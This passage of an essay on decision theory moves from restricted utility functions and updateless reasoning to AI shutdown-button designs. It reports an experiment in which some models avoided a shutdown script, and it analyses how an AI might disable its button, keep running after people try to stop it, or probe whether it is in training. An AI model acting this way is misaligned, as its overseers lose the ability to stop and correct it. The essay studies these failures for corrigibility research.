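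Satisfying Jeffrey's axioms is a fairly weak recommendation, because the agent that builds an arm to press its own shutdown button when the coin lands tails also satisfies them. Broome grants that causal decision theorists may have good objections to Jeffrey's theory as a guide to decisions, and defends it as a theory of what is valuable. But a designer who wants to use V_f to choose acts needs a guide to decisions.

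### Not caring and not believing

Savage called an event null if what happens in it never affects the agent's preferences. With a constant score, not-f is null whenever the agent can't influence f. *On rereading Savage* (2021) stresses that a null event need not be impossible, since the agent may just not care about it. *Qualitative Decision Theory with Sugeno Integrals* (2013) reports that, in Savage's theory, an event is null exactly when it and the impossible event rank as equally likely. Both are correct, because Savage's theory defines "more likely" by the agent's preferences between bets, and an agent that doesn't care what happens in an event won't prefer a bet on it to a bet on something impossible.

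One of Savage's axioms requires a preference between two outcomes to hold in every state that isn't null. The walker who cares only about rainy days prefers free hands to a burden when it rains, but is indifferent between them when it doesn't. She satisfies the axiom only because dry days are null for her. Savage's theorem then gives dry days a probability of 0, although she believes their probability is 0.4.

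No choice between acts that leave the probability of f alone can correct this mistake. Suppose every available act gives f the same probability p, which is greater than 0. The formula for a constant score then becomes

EU(a) = p × E[V | f, a] + (1 − p) × c.

Both p and c are the same for every act, so V_f ranks acts by E[V | f, a]. This is also the expected utility of a under the original V for an agent whose probabilities are P conditional on f, so the two agents rank all acts the same way. This is why the walker who ignores dry days chooses like the one who is certain of rain, because her scores are 0.6 times the other's.

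The same problem arises when an agent cares less about some worlds without ignoring them. A walker who gives dry days half the weight of rainy ones makes the same choices as one who weights them equally but thinks the chance of rain is 0.75. According to *The shape of incomplete preferences*, differences in the scale of utility between states have exactly the same effects as beliefs. Koch and colleagues show more generally that choices between policies reveal only the product of a state's probability and its utility, up to a constant that can differ between states.

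*Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) describes finding out an agent's beliefs and how much it values gains in different states as dual problems. But for a null event, the inference works in only one direction. An observer who knows that the walker thinks dry days have a probability of 0.4 can infer from her choices that she doesn't care about them, but if he knows only that she doesn't care about them, he can't infer from her choices how likely she thinks they are.

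Koch and colleagues get around the problem by also asking the decision-maker to compare different populations, for example to choose which of two cities should get a policy. The equivalent here is to offer the agent some influence over f. An agent that is certain of f would pay nothing to make f more likely, because it thinks f will hold anyway. An agent that believes f might fail would pay if V on f is above c. (If V on f happens to equal c, even this test fails.)

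### A bad bet that is not a sure loss

Suppose f has a probability of 0.01, and a dealer offers a bet in units of V, much like the one that offered the trustee a penny for the whole fund. The agent wins 1 if f holds and loses 1,000 if it doesn't. The bet itself has no effect on f. By the original V its expected value is

0.01 × 1 − 0.99 × 1,000 = −989.99.

Under V_f with a constant score, the loss doesn't count and the expected value is 0.01, so the agent accepts, however large the loss is. Switching between conditioning and intervention in V_f doesn't help, because the agent still compares a gain of 1 with nothing. An agent with no score outside f also accepts, because f is equally probable whether it accepts or refuses, and accepting is better in the f-worlds.

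Decision theorists often test probabilities with a Dutch book, a set of bets that the agent would accept individually but that together lose money in every possible case. The dealer's bet isn't a Dutch book, because the agent wins 1 in f-worlds. It loses 1,000 in the other worlds, but it doesn't count this as a loss.

The dealer also can't produce a loss in every f-world by adding more bets. The agent accepts only bets whose expected payoff given f is at least zero, so their total expected payoff given f is also at least zero, and the agent avoids a loss in at least one f-world. This assumes that the agent keeps the same probabilities throughout and that the bets don't affect f. The earlier money pump worked against the conditioning agent because f had different probabilities under L1 and L2.

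The bet does show how far V_f is from V. By the standard of V, the agent gives away 989.99 on average for something it values at 0.01, and in 99 worlds out of 100 it ends up 1,000 poorer. Anyone who cares about those worlds would be unwise to let it manage their money. An agent that cared about every world but was wrongly certain of f would take the same bet and could also satisfy the axioms. The critic can say that this agent has a false belief, but the agent with V_f may know that f will probably fail.

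### Preferences about what would have happened

The intervening agent values an outcome partly by what would have happened otherwise, and a V that concerns other worlds would also depend on what would have happened. Statisticians have recently debated whether such preferences are coherent, mostly using medical examples. A doctor might think it worse to kill a patient who would have survived without treatment than to fail to save one who would have died. A utility function that expresses this preference has to score a decision by both its actual result and the results the alternatives would have had. Koch and colleagues call this a counterfactual utility.

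Gelman and Mikhaeil object with a game of Russian roulette. A player has a gun that will kill him with probability 1/6 and may switch to one that will kill him with probability 1/7. He should obviously switch. But suppose that being killed by the switch counts twice as much as being saved by it. If the two guns are independent, switching saves him with probability 6/42 and kills him with probability 5/42, so its score is

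0.5 × 6/42 − 5/42 = −1/21,

and he keeps the more dangerous gun. Gelman and Mikhaeil conclude that utilities which depend on unrealised outcomes violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

Koch and colleagues reply that this depends on what counts as an outcome. They define an outcome as the decision taken, the result each available decision would have had, and any relevant facts about the person. They prove that preferences over lotteries on these larger outcomes satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity if and only if some counterfactual utility represents them. As they say, this follows immediately from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which assumes nothing about what the outcomes are. Adding an axiom that makes the agent indifferent to the results of decisions it did not take gives ordinary utility functions again.

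They also deny that the numbers are absurd in themselves. Suppose a judge can release an arrestee or impose cash bail, and that 5/6 of arrestees would avoid rearrest if released and 6/7 would under bail. If the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents the rearrest of about 14 per cent of arrestees and causes the rearrest of about 12 per cent. A judge who thinks harm by the state is especially bad might reasonably choose release. The example makes the preference less strange, but no more sensible for the man with the gun.

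Gelman and Mikhaeil's own remedy is to compare the chances of survival under each option before applying the extra weight for harm. Switching then scores 0.5 × (6/7 − 5/6) = 1/84, so the player switches. Koch and colleagues object that this procedure doesn't give a unique result. The same utility function can be written in another way that agrees with the first whenever the player is certain to live or certain to die, but gives −1/21 again when probabilities replace these certainties. They also show that the remedy can violate the independence axiom.

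Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, raise a different problem, with three hypothetical ways of treating tuberculosis. They rank the possible results from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects):

| Treatment | Results |
|---|---|
| None | 1 with probability 1/6, 4 with probability 5/6 |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 with probability 1/2, 5 with probability 1/2 |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 with probability 5/6, 6 with probability 1/6 |

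Suppose a doctor switches treatment whenever the new one would help at least as many patients as it would harm. At least half of patients would do better with strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half would do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. But at least two thirds would do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. So the doctor's preferences are circular, even though the average result is 3.5 for all three treatments.

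For Koch and colleagues, the cycle appears only when the preferences are translated back into preferences over actual results. In the larger space, choosing strong antibiotics when the alternative was no treatment is a different outcome from choosing them when the alternative was weak antibiotics, and the ranking of these outcomes is transitive. If the translation counts only the options on the current menu, preferences can depend on the menu and form a cycle. Koch and colleagues show that, to rule this out in general, the utility must be a score for the actual result plus a term that is the same whichever option the agent picks. That term never affects the choice, so the agent behaves as if only actual results mattered. If the agent instead always considers the full set of options, including those it can't currently choose, its preferences are transitive, but its ranking of two options may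 depend on a third and may violate independence and continuity over actual results.

This answers the charge that such preferences violate the axioms, but the doctor still seems somewhat exploitable. A dealer who offered her one pair of treatments at a time, and charged for each strict improvement, could bring her back to where she started with less money. She would avoid this if she treated the whole series of offers as a single decision, as an updateless agent would.

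Other critics reject the larger space because nobody observes what would have happened to the same patient under a different treatment. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) argues that counterfactual logic is never strictly necessary for determining harm. Koch and colleagues accept that data can't settle the expected value of a counterfactual utility unless the utility is a sum of terms that each depend on the result of one decision. They think the decision-maker should choose the utility function, and the statistician should find the best decision given that choice.

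Bradley and Stefánsson reach a similar conclusion from Jeffrey's theory. In one example, a hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, with equal claims to it. Many people would rather toss a coin than give the kidney directly to either patient. If the only outcomes are "Ann gets it" and "Bob gets it", expected utility theory can't represent this preference, because the average of two numbers is never greater than both. Bradley and Stefánsson therefore extend Jeffrey's propositions to include what would have happened under various suppositions. "Bob gets the kidney, and Ann would have got it if the coin had landed tails" can then be worth 1, while "Bob gets it, and would have got it anyway" is worth 0. If the same holds with the names reversed, the coin toss is worth 1 and giving the kidney directly to either patient is worth 0. These preferences satisfy Jeffrey's axioms.

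Some economists and philosophers regard separability as a requirement of reason. Paul Samuelson argued that since heads and tails can't both come up, what happens on one shouldn't "contaminate" the choice of what happens on the other. Broome later asked how something that never happens could affect the value of something that does. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that Samuelson's and Broome's remarks support "ethical actualism", the view that only the actual world matters, which doesn't by itself imply separability. They prove that, under a standard assumption about counterfactuals, an agent with Jeffrey's kind of preferences maximises expected utility only if it satisfies strong versions of both separability and ethical actualism, and treats what is the case as probabilistically independent of what would have been the case. This last condition is implausible, because someone who knows that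 a prize is in one of two boxes and opens the empty one knows that she would have found the prize in the other.

Koch and colleagues keep independence by including more in each outcome, but their approach requires the agent to compare situations it may never face. Bradley and Stefánsson keep the agent's actual probabilities and give up independence. A constant-score V_f needs neither of these defences if V judges each world only by what happens in it. If V also judges an f-world by what would have happened if f were false, Koch and colleagues' approach still makes the agent coherent. But each outcome in which f holds then includes what would have happened if f were false, and changing that part of the outcome can change the agent's preferences. So not-f is no longer a null event, even though every excluded world has the same score.

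## Not caring about a world, and learning that it is not the actual one

A walker who doesn't care about dry days and a walker who is certain of rain both take an umbrella. Some writers conclude that there is no deep difference between the two. They hold that a probability measures how much an agent cares about a world, so learning that a world isn't actual amounts to ceasing to care about it. If they are right, every agent that learns from evidence already has something like a restricted utility function. But an agent that learns a world isn't actual and an agent that doesn't care about that world can behave differently when asked to commit in advance.

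### Probabilities as caring weights

Dai's *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009) describes four interpretations of the probability of a world. If only one world is real, the probability could be the agent's degree of belief that this world is the real one. If all possible worlds are real, it could be the agent's degree of belief that the agent is in this world. If reality comes in degrees, it could measure how real the world is. Finally, if all possible worlds are real, it could measure how much the agent cares about each one.

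On the last reading, probabilities are caring weights. The expected utility formula stays the same, because it only multiplies each weight by a utility. A walker who gives rain 0.6 and dry weather 0.4 cares one and a half times as much about what happens when it rains as about what happens when it's dry.

Dai's main worry about all four readings is that the weights seem arbitrary. An agent's starting weights should express total ignorance, but any particular set of weights contains some information. A well-known proposal treats each world as the output of a computer program and gives more weight to worlds with shorter programs, but a program's length depends on the programming language. David Matolcsi's *Probabilities are not the right concept* (from around spring 2026, judging by its examples) gives the example of a friend who says there is a 50 per cent chance that Bigfoot is in the next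 room. In some contrived language, the world with Bigfoot there would have a very short program. Dai leans towards the caring reading because arbitrary values are less of a problem than arbitrary beliefs.

Scott Garrabrant defends a version in which there is no fact about which worlds exist. He hopes the creatures in a mathematically defined universe live happy lives even if nobody ever runs that universe on a computer, though he cares less if its laws are very complicated. He still prepares for the sun to rise tomorrow because it rises in the simple worlds, which he cares about more.

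Caring more about simpler worlds may look unfair to creatures in complicated ones. Garrabrant answers this charge in the discussion of Benya's (2014) post *I like simplicity, but not THAT much*, which criticises his view. Suppose that each world is encoded by endless strings of ones and zeros, and that the machine running it may read only the beginning of a string. A 10-bit program begins one string in 1,024, and a 20-bit program begins about one in a million. Someone who cares equally about every string therefore cares roughly a thousand times as much about the simpler world.

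### Objections to the caring reading

If the weights are values, it is unclear why anyone shouldn't choose pleasant ones. A commenter on *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* suggested caring only about worlds where everything turns out as he wishes. Dai replied that people also care about worlds where things go badly, and probably wouldn't put all their money into lottery tickets if convinced that every possible world was real. This explains why most people don't plan wishfully, but it doesn't show that someone who did would be making a mistake.

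The caring reading may also let someone defend any theory. One of Benya's commenters imagined a universe so large that everything physically possible happens somewhere in it. A man who believes in a teapot between Mars and Jupiter could say he has copies in solar systems with such a teapot, and that those are the copies he cares about. Garrabrant granted that there is no objective difference of principle between this and his own view, though he thinks simple worlds really are more important, in the same way that killing really is bad. The commenter pointed out that an experiment then couldn't settle a dispute between people who give worlds different weights. Those who turned out to be wrong could say they must live in a more complicated world than the ones they care most about.

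Benya accepts much of Garrabrant's view, but doubts that concern falls off so steeply with complexity. Suppose a bell rings and a voice tells everyone on Earth that all possible experiences are equally real. Only a fairly complicated world would contain such an event. Benya would like to act as if existence matters until something like this happens, and to change plans afterwards. Benya thinks this is a good plan, partly because ignoring the difference between existing and not existing would be very bad if the difference turned out to be real. With strict simplicity weights the plan is silly, because it gives up a little in the simple worlds to act well in worlds that hardly count. Dai, commenting on the post, was also wary of saying that people should care more about simple worlds.

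Matolcsi objects that probability and value are hard to separate in unusual cases. He considers defining a person's probabilities by the bets they would accept. Bets for money are unreliable because the value of money can depend on the outcome. For example, ten dollars paid only if there is hyperinflation isn't worth much. So he tries bets whose prizes are experiences, and applies them to the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers wake Beauty once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and a drug makes her forget each waking. At each waking she chooses between getting a chocolate if the coin landed heads and getting one if a random draw with chance p succeeds. The value of p at which she is indifferent is her probability of heads.

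If two forgotten chocolates are worth twice as much as one, betting on heads is worth 0.5 chocolates on average, and betting on the draw is worth 0.5p + 0.5 × 2p = 1.5p. She is then indifferent at p = 1/3. But she may think that having an identical experience twice is no better than having it once. In that case only the chance of at least one chocolate matters, and she is indifferent when

0.5p + 0.5 × (1 − (1 − p)²) = 0.5,

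which gives p ≈ 0.382. So her "probability" of heads depends on how much she values repeated experiences. Matolcsi still finds probabilities useful for everyday questions such as whether it will rain.

The last post in his sequence, *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, keeps the idea of caring weights but rejects Garrabrant's. Matolcsi gives only about 0.1 per cent of his concern to worlds weighted by mathematical simplicity and divides the rest among many other weightings, such as one that favours the most dramatic worlds. A very dramatic world would probably have dragons, but he seems to live in a world governed by a few simple laws. He estimates that someone in such a world can affect only about 0.025 per cent of his total concern through the other weightings. Simplicity therefore accounts for 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.025) = 80 per cent of the concern he can still act on. Further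 considerations, such as how little he knows about helping dramatic worlds, raise this to about 99 per cent. He admits that he made the numbers up. In this scheme, evidence changes which of his concerns he can act on, but not the caring weights themselves.

The caring reading has a practical drawback for a designer. The trustee should be able to believe that the boy will probably stay at home without caring what happens if he does. A designer who uses a single weight for both belief and concern cannot describe such a trustee. The designer therefore has good reason to keep the two numbers separate, even if only their product can often be inferred from choices.

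### Updating as indifference

The caring reading also suggests another way to describe learning. An agent normally updates on an observation by assigning zero probability to the worlds where it wouldn't have made that observation. It could instead keep its original probabilities and be indifferent to what happens in those worlds.

Let f be the event that the agent exists as an observer who makes this observation. An agent that updates on f scores an act a by E[V | f, a], the conditional form of V_f. An agent that is indifferent to worlds where f is false scores it by P(f if a) × E[V | f, a], the constant form with c = 0. As before, the two scores rank acts the same way if the agent's policy can't change the probability of f.

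But both can go badly wrong if the policy influences which worlds are in f. Suppose a very reliable predictor wakes a woman in the year 2100 and hands her a box with a button. Pressing it would cost her 1 unit of V. The predictor explains that she gets the box in only two cases. Either humanity has flourished and the predictor expected her to press, or humanity has died out and the predictor expected her not to. In all other cases she would have woken up without a box. Say that a flourishing humanity is worth 1,000,000, that it had a prior probability of 0.5, and that the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time:

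| | Updating | Indifference | Updateless, with V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press | 989,999 | 494,999.5 | 499,999.5 |
| Don't press | 10,000 | 5,000 | 500,000 |

The woman who updates presses the button, because pressing makes it almost certain that she is in a world where humanity flourished. But humanity's fate doesn't depend on the button, so she loses 1 unit for nothing. She would also press under indifference, because she gets the box with probability 0.5 under either policy, so each policy scores exactly half of what it scores under updating. Like the agent that built an arm to press its own shutdown button when a coin landed tails, she gains nothing except that the bad worlds no longer count.

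An agent may have a reason to take one box in Newcomb's problem that doesn't apply to pressing the button, because the two policies would have different effects if it chose them before either story began. A policy of taking one box leads the predictor to put a million dollars in the box, while a policy of pressing affects only when the predictor hands over the button and whether the woman pays the cost.

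Someone could have the preferences that indifference describes, and for that person pressing would be correct. But these preferences are strange, because the woman would have to care nothing about a version of herself who was exactly the same until five seconds ago and then didn't receive a box. Few people are that selfish. If she does have these preferences, they are her utility function, and she can maximise it with updateless reasoning.

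If indifference is only a mathematical device for updating, it requires a utility for worlds where the agent doesn't exist, which ordinary updating doesn't need. Suppose a predictor creates an agent only if it expects the agent to press a button. If not existing has utility 0, the agent presses when its life would be worth 5, but not if someone first subtracts 10 from V throughout while nonexistence stays at 0. This is the problem of choosing c again. One could instead rule out a world only if the agent would fail to exist there under every available policy, but the answer would then depend on which policies someone listed.

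### Three agents and one coin

Counterfactual mugging shows how an agent that doesn't care about a world differs from one that has learned that the world isn't actual. In Vladimir Nesov's version, the faces of the coin are the other way round from Dai's, so the predictor asks for the 100 dollars on tails and rewards a willing payer with 10,000 on heads. Measure utility in dollars gained or lost, so that refusing is worth 0, and suppose that the predictor never errs. The coin has landed tails, and three agents must decide whether to pay:

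| Agent | Heads | Tails | Value of paying | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updateless, counts both | 10,000 | −100 | 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950 | Pays |
| Counts only tails-worlds | ignored | −100 | −100 | Refuses |
| Counts only heads-worlds | 10,000 | ignored | 10,000 | Pays |

The last two values are conditional on the worlds each agent counts. If each agent gave the other worlds a constant score of 0, these values would be half as large, but the choices would be the same.

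The agent that counts only tails-worlds behaves like an ordinary agent that has updated on seeing tails. But before the toss, the ordinary agent still counts both outcomes, so it would commit itself to paying and would give up any amount under 4,950 dollars for the chance to do so. The agent that counts only tails-worlds would refuse the commitment even if it were free. It therefore never regrets its earlier preferences or wants to rewrite itself, whereas the ordinary agent wants to stop its later self from updating.

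The agent that counts only heads-worlds pays, because it ignores what it loses on tails. It would give up everything it owned on tails to gain a cent on heads, much as V_f accepted the dealer's bad bet. It also has to be updateless. If it updated on seeing tails, no world it cared about would remain, and it would have no reason to pay or to refuse.

An agent can also care less about the other world without ignoring it. Suppose that, after seeing tails, it gives the heads-world k times the weight of the tails-world. It pays if k × 10,000 is more than 100, so k only has to exceed 0.01. If the prize were 101 dollars, k would have to exceed 100/101, or about 0.99. A fully updateless agent (k = 1) would still pay, but an agent with k = 0.98 would refuse.

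Another compromise is to keep the agent's concern for others fixed while its concern for itself shifts towards the worlds that fit its observations. Such an agent might pay if the money paid out on heads went to a hospital, but refuse if it went to another version of itself.

Another way to understand the updateless agent is that it doesn't care about heads-worlds at all. It may believe that only the tails-world is actual, and care only about doing the right thing there, where "right" means whatever maximises a fixed function that its builder gave it. The weights in the function are then just part of a rule the agent follows, much as someone might keep promises regardless of the consequences. After paying, this agent is 100 dollars poorer but has everything it wanted. On this view nobody can really mug it, because it succeeds by its own standard whenever it follows its rule.

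This makes the payment easier to understand, but it doesn't change what the agent does. The builder still has to choose the function, and has an ordinary reason to choose one that makes the agent pay, because an agent that pays has higher expected earnings before the toss. This interpretation also assumes that the function adds up a separate score for each world, which isn't true of all Dai's updateless agents.

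### Insurance against never existing

Armstrong argues in *Acausal trade* that an agent may have good reason to become updateless and still have no reason to honour certain deals. He reasons that a causal agent that foresees a counterfactual mugging will change itself into one that pays, because it expects to profit. But if the agent first thinks about the problem when the predictor announces that the coin has landed tails, it can no longer gain anything by changing, so it should keep its money.

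Armstrong compares this with a predictor who asks for money because 17 × 19 = 323. The agent may be briefly unsure of the product and could promise at that point to pay regardless of the answer, but it would do better to do the multiplication.

An agent that expects to meet muggers can change itself beforehand, but it can't do anything before it exists. Suppose a predictor tells it that there was a 50 per cent chance that someone with radically different values would have been born in its place. Before either existed, a deal in which each promised to serve the other's values to some extent might have been good for both. But the existing agent gains nothing by honouring such a deal now, and wouldn't have gained at any earlier point in its life. As Armstrong puts it, "Never-existence insurance always arrives too late." An agent that refuses will also never gain by changing its mind.

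Armstrong allows some exceptions. Someone might have simulated both agents beforehand and let them negotiate, and agreeing would then have benefited the simulations. An agent that isn't sure whether it is the simulation may therefore do well to agree. Complying may also benefit the agent if a large network of agents enforces such deals. Finally, if there really are worlds in which the agent never existed, and it cares what happens in them, it has something to gain there. Armstrong regards this as ordinary acausal trade. He sees no philosophical distinction between other worlds and parts of our own world that are causally disconnected from us.

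A defender of updateless choice can reply that an agent shouldn't wait until a policy becomes profitable. Suppose the coin toss happened a million years ago, and the opposite result would have led the predictor to make the sky green. Everyone alive has always seen a blue sky, so nobody ever had a chance to insure themselves before the result was visible. If the sky had been green, these people would have been merely possible, but the predictor could still have worked out what they would do, and their decisions would have affected real people under the green sky. Merely possible people reason as actual people do, so if actual people refuse on the grounds that they exist, the possible ones do too. A policy of refusing can therefore lose a great deal by the standard of the prior.

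This argument shows that refusing is a bad policy if worlds with a green sky count, which Armstrong already accepts by making an exception for agents that care about those worlds. It gives agents that don't care about them no reason to pay, so the two sides mostly disagree about which worlds should count. But the claim that nobody could ever have insured themselves may be too strong. A person can know all her life that the sky is blue without knowing, until the predictor tells her, that a blue sky means she has lost a bet. Before then, she could have promised to pay if the sky's colour turned out to be the losing one.

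### Choosing an event for f

A designer who wants an agent to care only about worlds where it exists should say whether f means that the agent exists at some time, or that it exists as the observer making this particular decision. The second definition leads to the trouble with the button. Under the first, nothing the agent observes during its life can show that f is false, so it never has to revise which worlds it cares about. If it is updateless, it pays in an ordinary counterfactual mugging, because it exists whether the coin lands heads or tails. It has no reason of its own to honour deals with agents that might have existed in its place. But if somebody decides whether to create the agent by predicting what it would do, the agent's policy influences f. If the excluded worlds all get a constant score c, the value of c then determines whether the agent wants to be created.

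If f is the event that a world fits the agent's observations, f changes whenever the agent sees something new. The agent then behaves like an ordinary updating agent, as long as its policy doesn't influence what it observes. But it cares today about worlds it will ignore tomorrow, so it will give up resources to constrain its later choices. The designer can prevent this by defining f using only observations made before a fixed date. An updateless agent of this kind pays the mugger if the coin lands after that date, and refuses if it saw the coin land tails before then.

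If f is an outside event, such as a coin toss or the boy's enrolment, its meaning doesn't change as the agent learns more. An outside event that the agent can't influence is usually the safest choice for f, because the agent has no reason to try to make f true and won't disagree with its later self about which worlds count. The problem arises when the agent learns that f is false. A trustee who updates on the news that the boy will never enrol has nothing left to care about, and might let him starve or give the fund to the first person who asks. An updateless trustee still ranks his policies by how things go in the worlds where the boy enrols. He would feed the boy at home if, for example, a benefactor pays a student's fees only when she predicts that his trustee would have looked after him if he hadn't enrolled. Without such a benefactor, the updateless trustee has no reason to feed the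 boy either.

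## Shutdown designs that use restricted utility functions

As the choice of c showed, an AI system has a reason to keep people from pressing its stop button if it values shutting down too little, and a reason to press the button itself if it values shutting down too much. Thornley states the problem as designing an agent that shuts down when somebody presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Restricted utility functions looked promising because an agent gains nothing by influencing the button if it counts only worlds where something else has settled the button's position.

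There is some evidence that AI models resist shutdown, as designers fear. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems, and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would start a shutdown script. Three models from 2025 (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) avoided shutdown and kept answering in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut this to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When a team at DeepMind also told three leading models how to shut themselves down, the resistance disappeared.

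Thorstad doubts that an agent needs to be made indifferent to its shutdown button. He compares the agent to his dog, which drops whatever it has found on a walk when told to, even though it would like to eat it. A request to shut down is evidence that continuing would do harm, so an agent that cares about harm, or about what people want, already has a reason to comply. This seems right for an agent with roughly the right values. But people want a stop button mainly in case V is wrong, and the designs below are meant to work even then.

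### Utility indifference by a random draw

Let V stand for the agent's ordinary goals and S for a utility function that rewards shutting down. People can press the button at one particular time. Before then, a hidden device makes a random draw. With a small probability ε it holds the button up, so that nobody can press it. With the same probability ε it presses the button automatically. Otherwise it does nothing and the button works normally. The agent can see the button's position but not the result of the draw. Its utility function is

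U = q × [device holds the button up] × V + (1 − q) × [device presses the button] × S.

Each square bracket equals 1 if the device does what the bracket describes and 0 otherwise, and q is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses.

Here f is the event that the device acts in either way, and every other world scores 0. This is the constant form, but because f depends only on chance, it leads to the same choices as conditioning on f or setting the button by intervention:

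EU(a) = ε × (q × E[V | do(unpressed), a] + (1 − q) × E[S | do(pressed), a]).

This is why the design has the name causal-counterfactual utility indifference.

Suppose q is 0.5. Until people can press the button, the agent maximises the average of V and S. Once it sees the button's position, it pursues V if the button is up and S if it is down. It will therefore tend to gather resources early and put off important decisions. For example, starting a project immediately might be worth 10 under V but −12 under S, because a half-finished project is hard to shut down. Waiting might be worth 8 under V and 0 under S. Starting averages −1 and waiting averages 4, so the agent waits.

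The agent has no reason to push the button or protect it, because in every world it cares about, the device has already fixed the button's position and physical force has no effect. *Stop buttons and causal graphs*, which reinvents the idea independently, notes that such an agent ignores a hand moving towards the button but switches off when it sees somebody press the button. The agent also won't avoid standing on the button if someone leaves it on the floor.

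The value of q determines how much the agent prepares for being stopped. With q very close to 1, it plans almost as if nobody will ever press the button. If q matches how often people actually leave the button alone, the weighting is the same as in the paperclips and staples example.

### Two problems with utility indifference

If ε is 0.001, the agent ignores worlds with a combined probability of 99.8 per cent. In the remaining worlds, the button's position is unrelated to what people want, and the agent bets as if this were true in every world.

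Suppose people want to press the button with probability 0.1, and a dealer offers a bet on whether its final position will match their wishes. The agent wins 3 if it doesn't match and loses 2 if it does, in units that V and S both count. When the device holds the button up, there is a mismatch with probability 0.1, and when the device presses it, with probability 0.9. With q = 0.5 these average to one half, so the bet scores

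0.001 × (0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2) = 0.0005,

and the agent accepts. But a mismatch can occur only if the device acts, and its overall probability is 0.001 × 0.1 + 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.001. On average, then, the bet loses 0.999 × 2 − 0.001 × 3 = 1.995.

The earlier bad bet also arises here, but the dealer no longer needs to know anything about the device. Anyone who notices that people usually get what they want when the button works can profit from an agent that acts as if they don't.

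A careful designer may still overlook some of these bets, because the details of the intervention matter. Consider a variant that always adds a correction for the position the button didn't take:

U = V + E[S | do(pressed)] if nobody presses the button, and S + E[V | do(unpressed)] if somebody does.

Suppose people are certain to press the button. A dealer asks the agent for 1 unit of V and promises 2 in return if nobody presses it. The intervention changes the button's signal but not whether people press it, so the agent expects to lose 1 unit and refuses. If the dealer instead promises to pay when the signal reads "unpressed", the agent expects to gain 1 unit and accepts. The signal will actually read "pressed", so the agent gives away a unit of V for nothing. A designer could try to make the agent assume that nobody else can respond to the signal, but this would be difficult to set up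 and rather artificial.

The other problem is that the agent plans for the rare worlds it counts, even when this makes the common ones worse. In some of those rare worlds, people want to stop the agent and find that the button doesn't work. What they do next may greatly affect V, so the agent has a reason to prepare for it even though it almost never happens. Suppose preparing lowers V by 1 in every world but raises it by 20 when the device holds up a button that people want to press. Within the worlds where the device holds the button up, preparing changes V by 0.1 × 20 − 1 = 1 on average, so the agent prepares. Over all worlds, the average change is 0.0001 × 20 − 1 = −0.998. The preparations may also be bad for people, since in those rare worlds the agent wants to keep running after people have tried to stop it.

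Neither problem involves incoherence, since the constant form satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and the agent can know exactly how rarely the device acts. The designer used a rare event to make the agent indifferent to the button, but the agent then cares about nothing except that event. Making ε larger would help with both problems, but the button would then often fail or go off by itself.

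### Counterfactuals about what people want

*Stop button* intervenes on people's wishes instead of on the button. For any quantity X, let X_s be the value X would have if a human tried to press the button, and X_f the value it would have if nobody tried. Let B measure whether somebody or something presses the button and the AI then shuts down, within a minute or so. The AI chooses its policy to maximise

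U = B_s + V_f.

Here f is the event that nobody tries to press the shutdown button, and V_f is V with f imposed by intervention. The other term imposes the opposite event and measures whether the AI would shut down. The AI behaves roughly as if a fair coin had decided whether it should stop or continue, and people's wishes revealed the result.

Suppose that B is 1 if the AI shuts down as intended and 0 otherwise, and that V runs from 0 to 1. The numbers below are only illustrative, but they follow the pattern of the scenarios that *Stop button* works through:

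| Policy or outcome | B_s | V_f | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI works and keeps the button within reach | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| The AI presses the button at once | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The AI works but locks the button away | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| People trust the AI so much that they destroy the button | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The AI stops when asked, but machines it has built carry on | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

Locking the button away does not increase V_f, because V counts only in worlds where nobody tries to press the button. Unlike an agent that uses the random draw, this one has a reason to keep its button within people's reach, because B_s is high only if a person who tried to stop the AI would succeed. It would even try to talk grateful users out of destroying the button.

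The last row shows a serious gap, because an AI that stops on request gets the maximum score even if its machines go on to do exactly what people wanted to prevent. *Stop button* lists this flaw and several others. The AI has a reason to watch people closely for any wish to press the button, in case someone tries to press it but doesn't reach it. It also has a reason to keep people alive, since dead people can't try to press the button, but not necessarily in good conditions. The threat of shutdown doesn't encourage the AI to behave well, because it assumes that its behaviour doesn't affect whether people want to stop it.

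The relative scale of B and V matters too. If V could reach 100 while B stayed between 0 and 1, and accidents such as a falling box had a 2 per cent chance of setting off the button early, those accidents would lower V_f by about 2 units. Disabling the button would lower B_s by at most 1 unit, so the AI would disable it. This resembles the problem of choosing c, but arises from accidents instead of people's decisions.

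A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *stop button towards a causal solution* tested the proposal on two imaginary days. On Monday, V is going badly, and the AI might consider frightening people into shutting it down, which would be worth 1. The design seems to rule this out, because fear the AI causes isn't an intervention. On Tuesday, the AI prepares something terrible, and this makes people want to stop it. The commenter asked why the AI should respect that wish if a wish it caused doesn't count on Monday.

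The author answers that imposing something that is already true changes nothing. On Tuesday people are trying to press the button, so B_s is the value B actually has, and blocking them lowers it. On Monday nobody is trying, but the AI already gets the full value of B_s for being willing to stop if people did try, so frightening them would add nothing. This answers the puzzle for an AI that really maximises B_s + V_f over whole policies.

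It is less clear whether training would produce such an AI. The proposal is to train it in simulated worlds where something outside the simulation fixes what people want. The commenter pointed out that in the real world people's wishes depend on what the AI does, so the AI would face a situation it never met in training. It might also learn to test which kind of simulation it was in, by behaving alarmingly and watching whether people's reactions looked natural. The author replied that training gives no incentive for such tests, because the AI never affects people's wishes in either kind of simulation. The commenter thought that a capable AI would have learned to investigate strange situations anyway, because this helps with many other tasks. The author later admitted to having underestimated the problem of unfamiliar situations.

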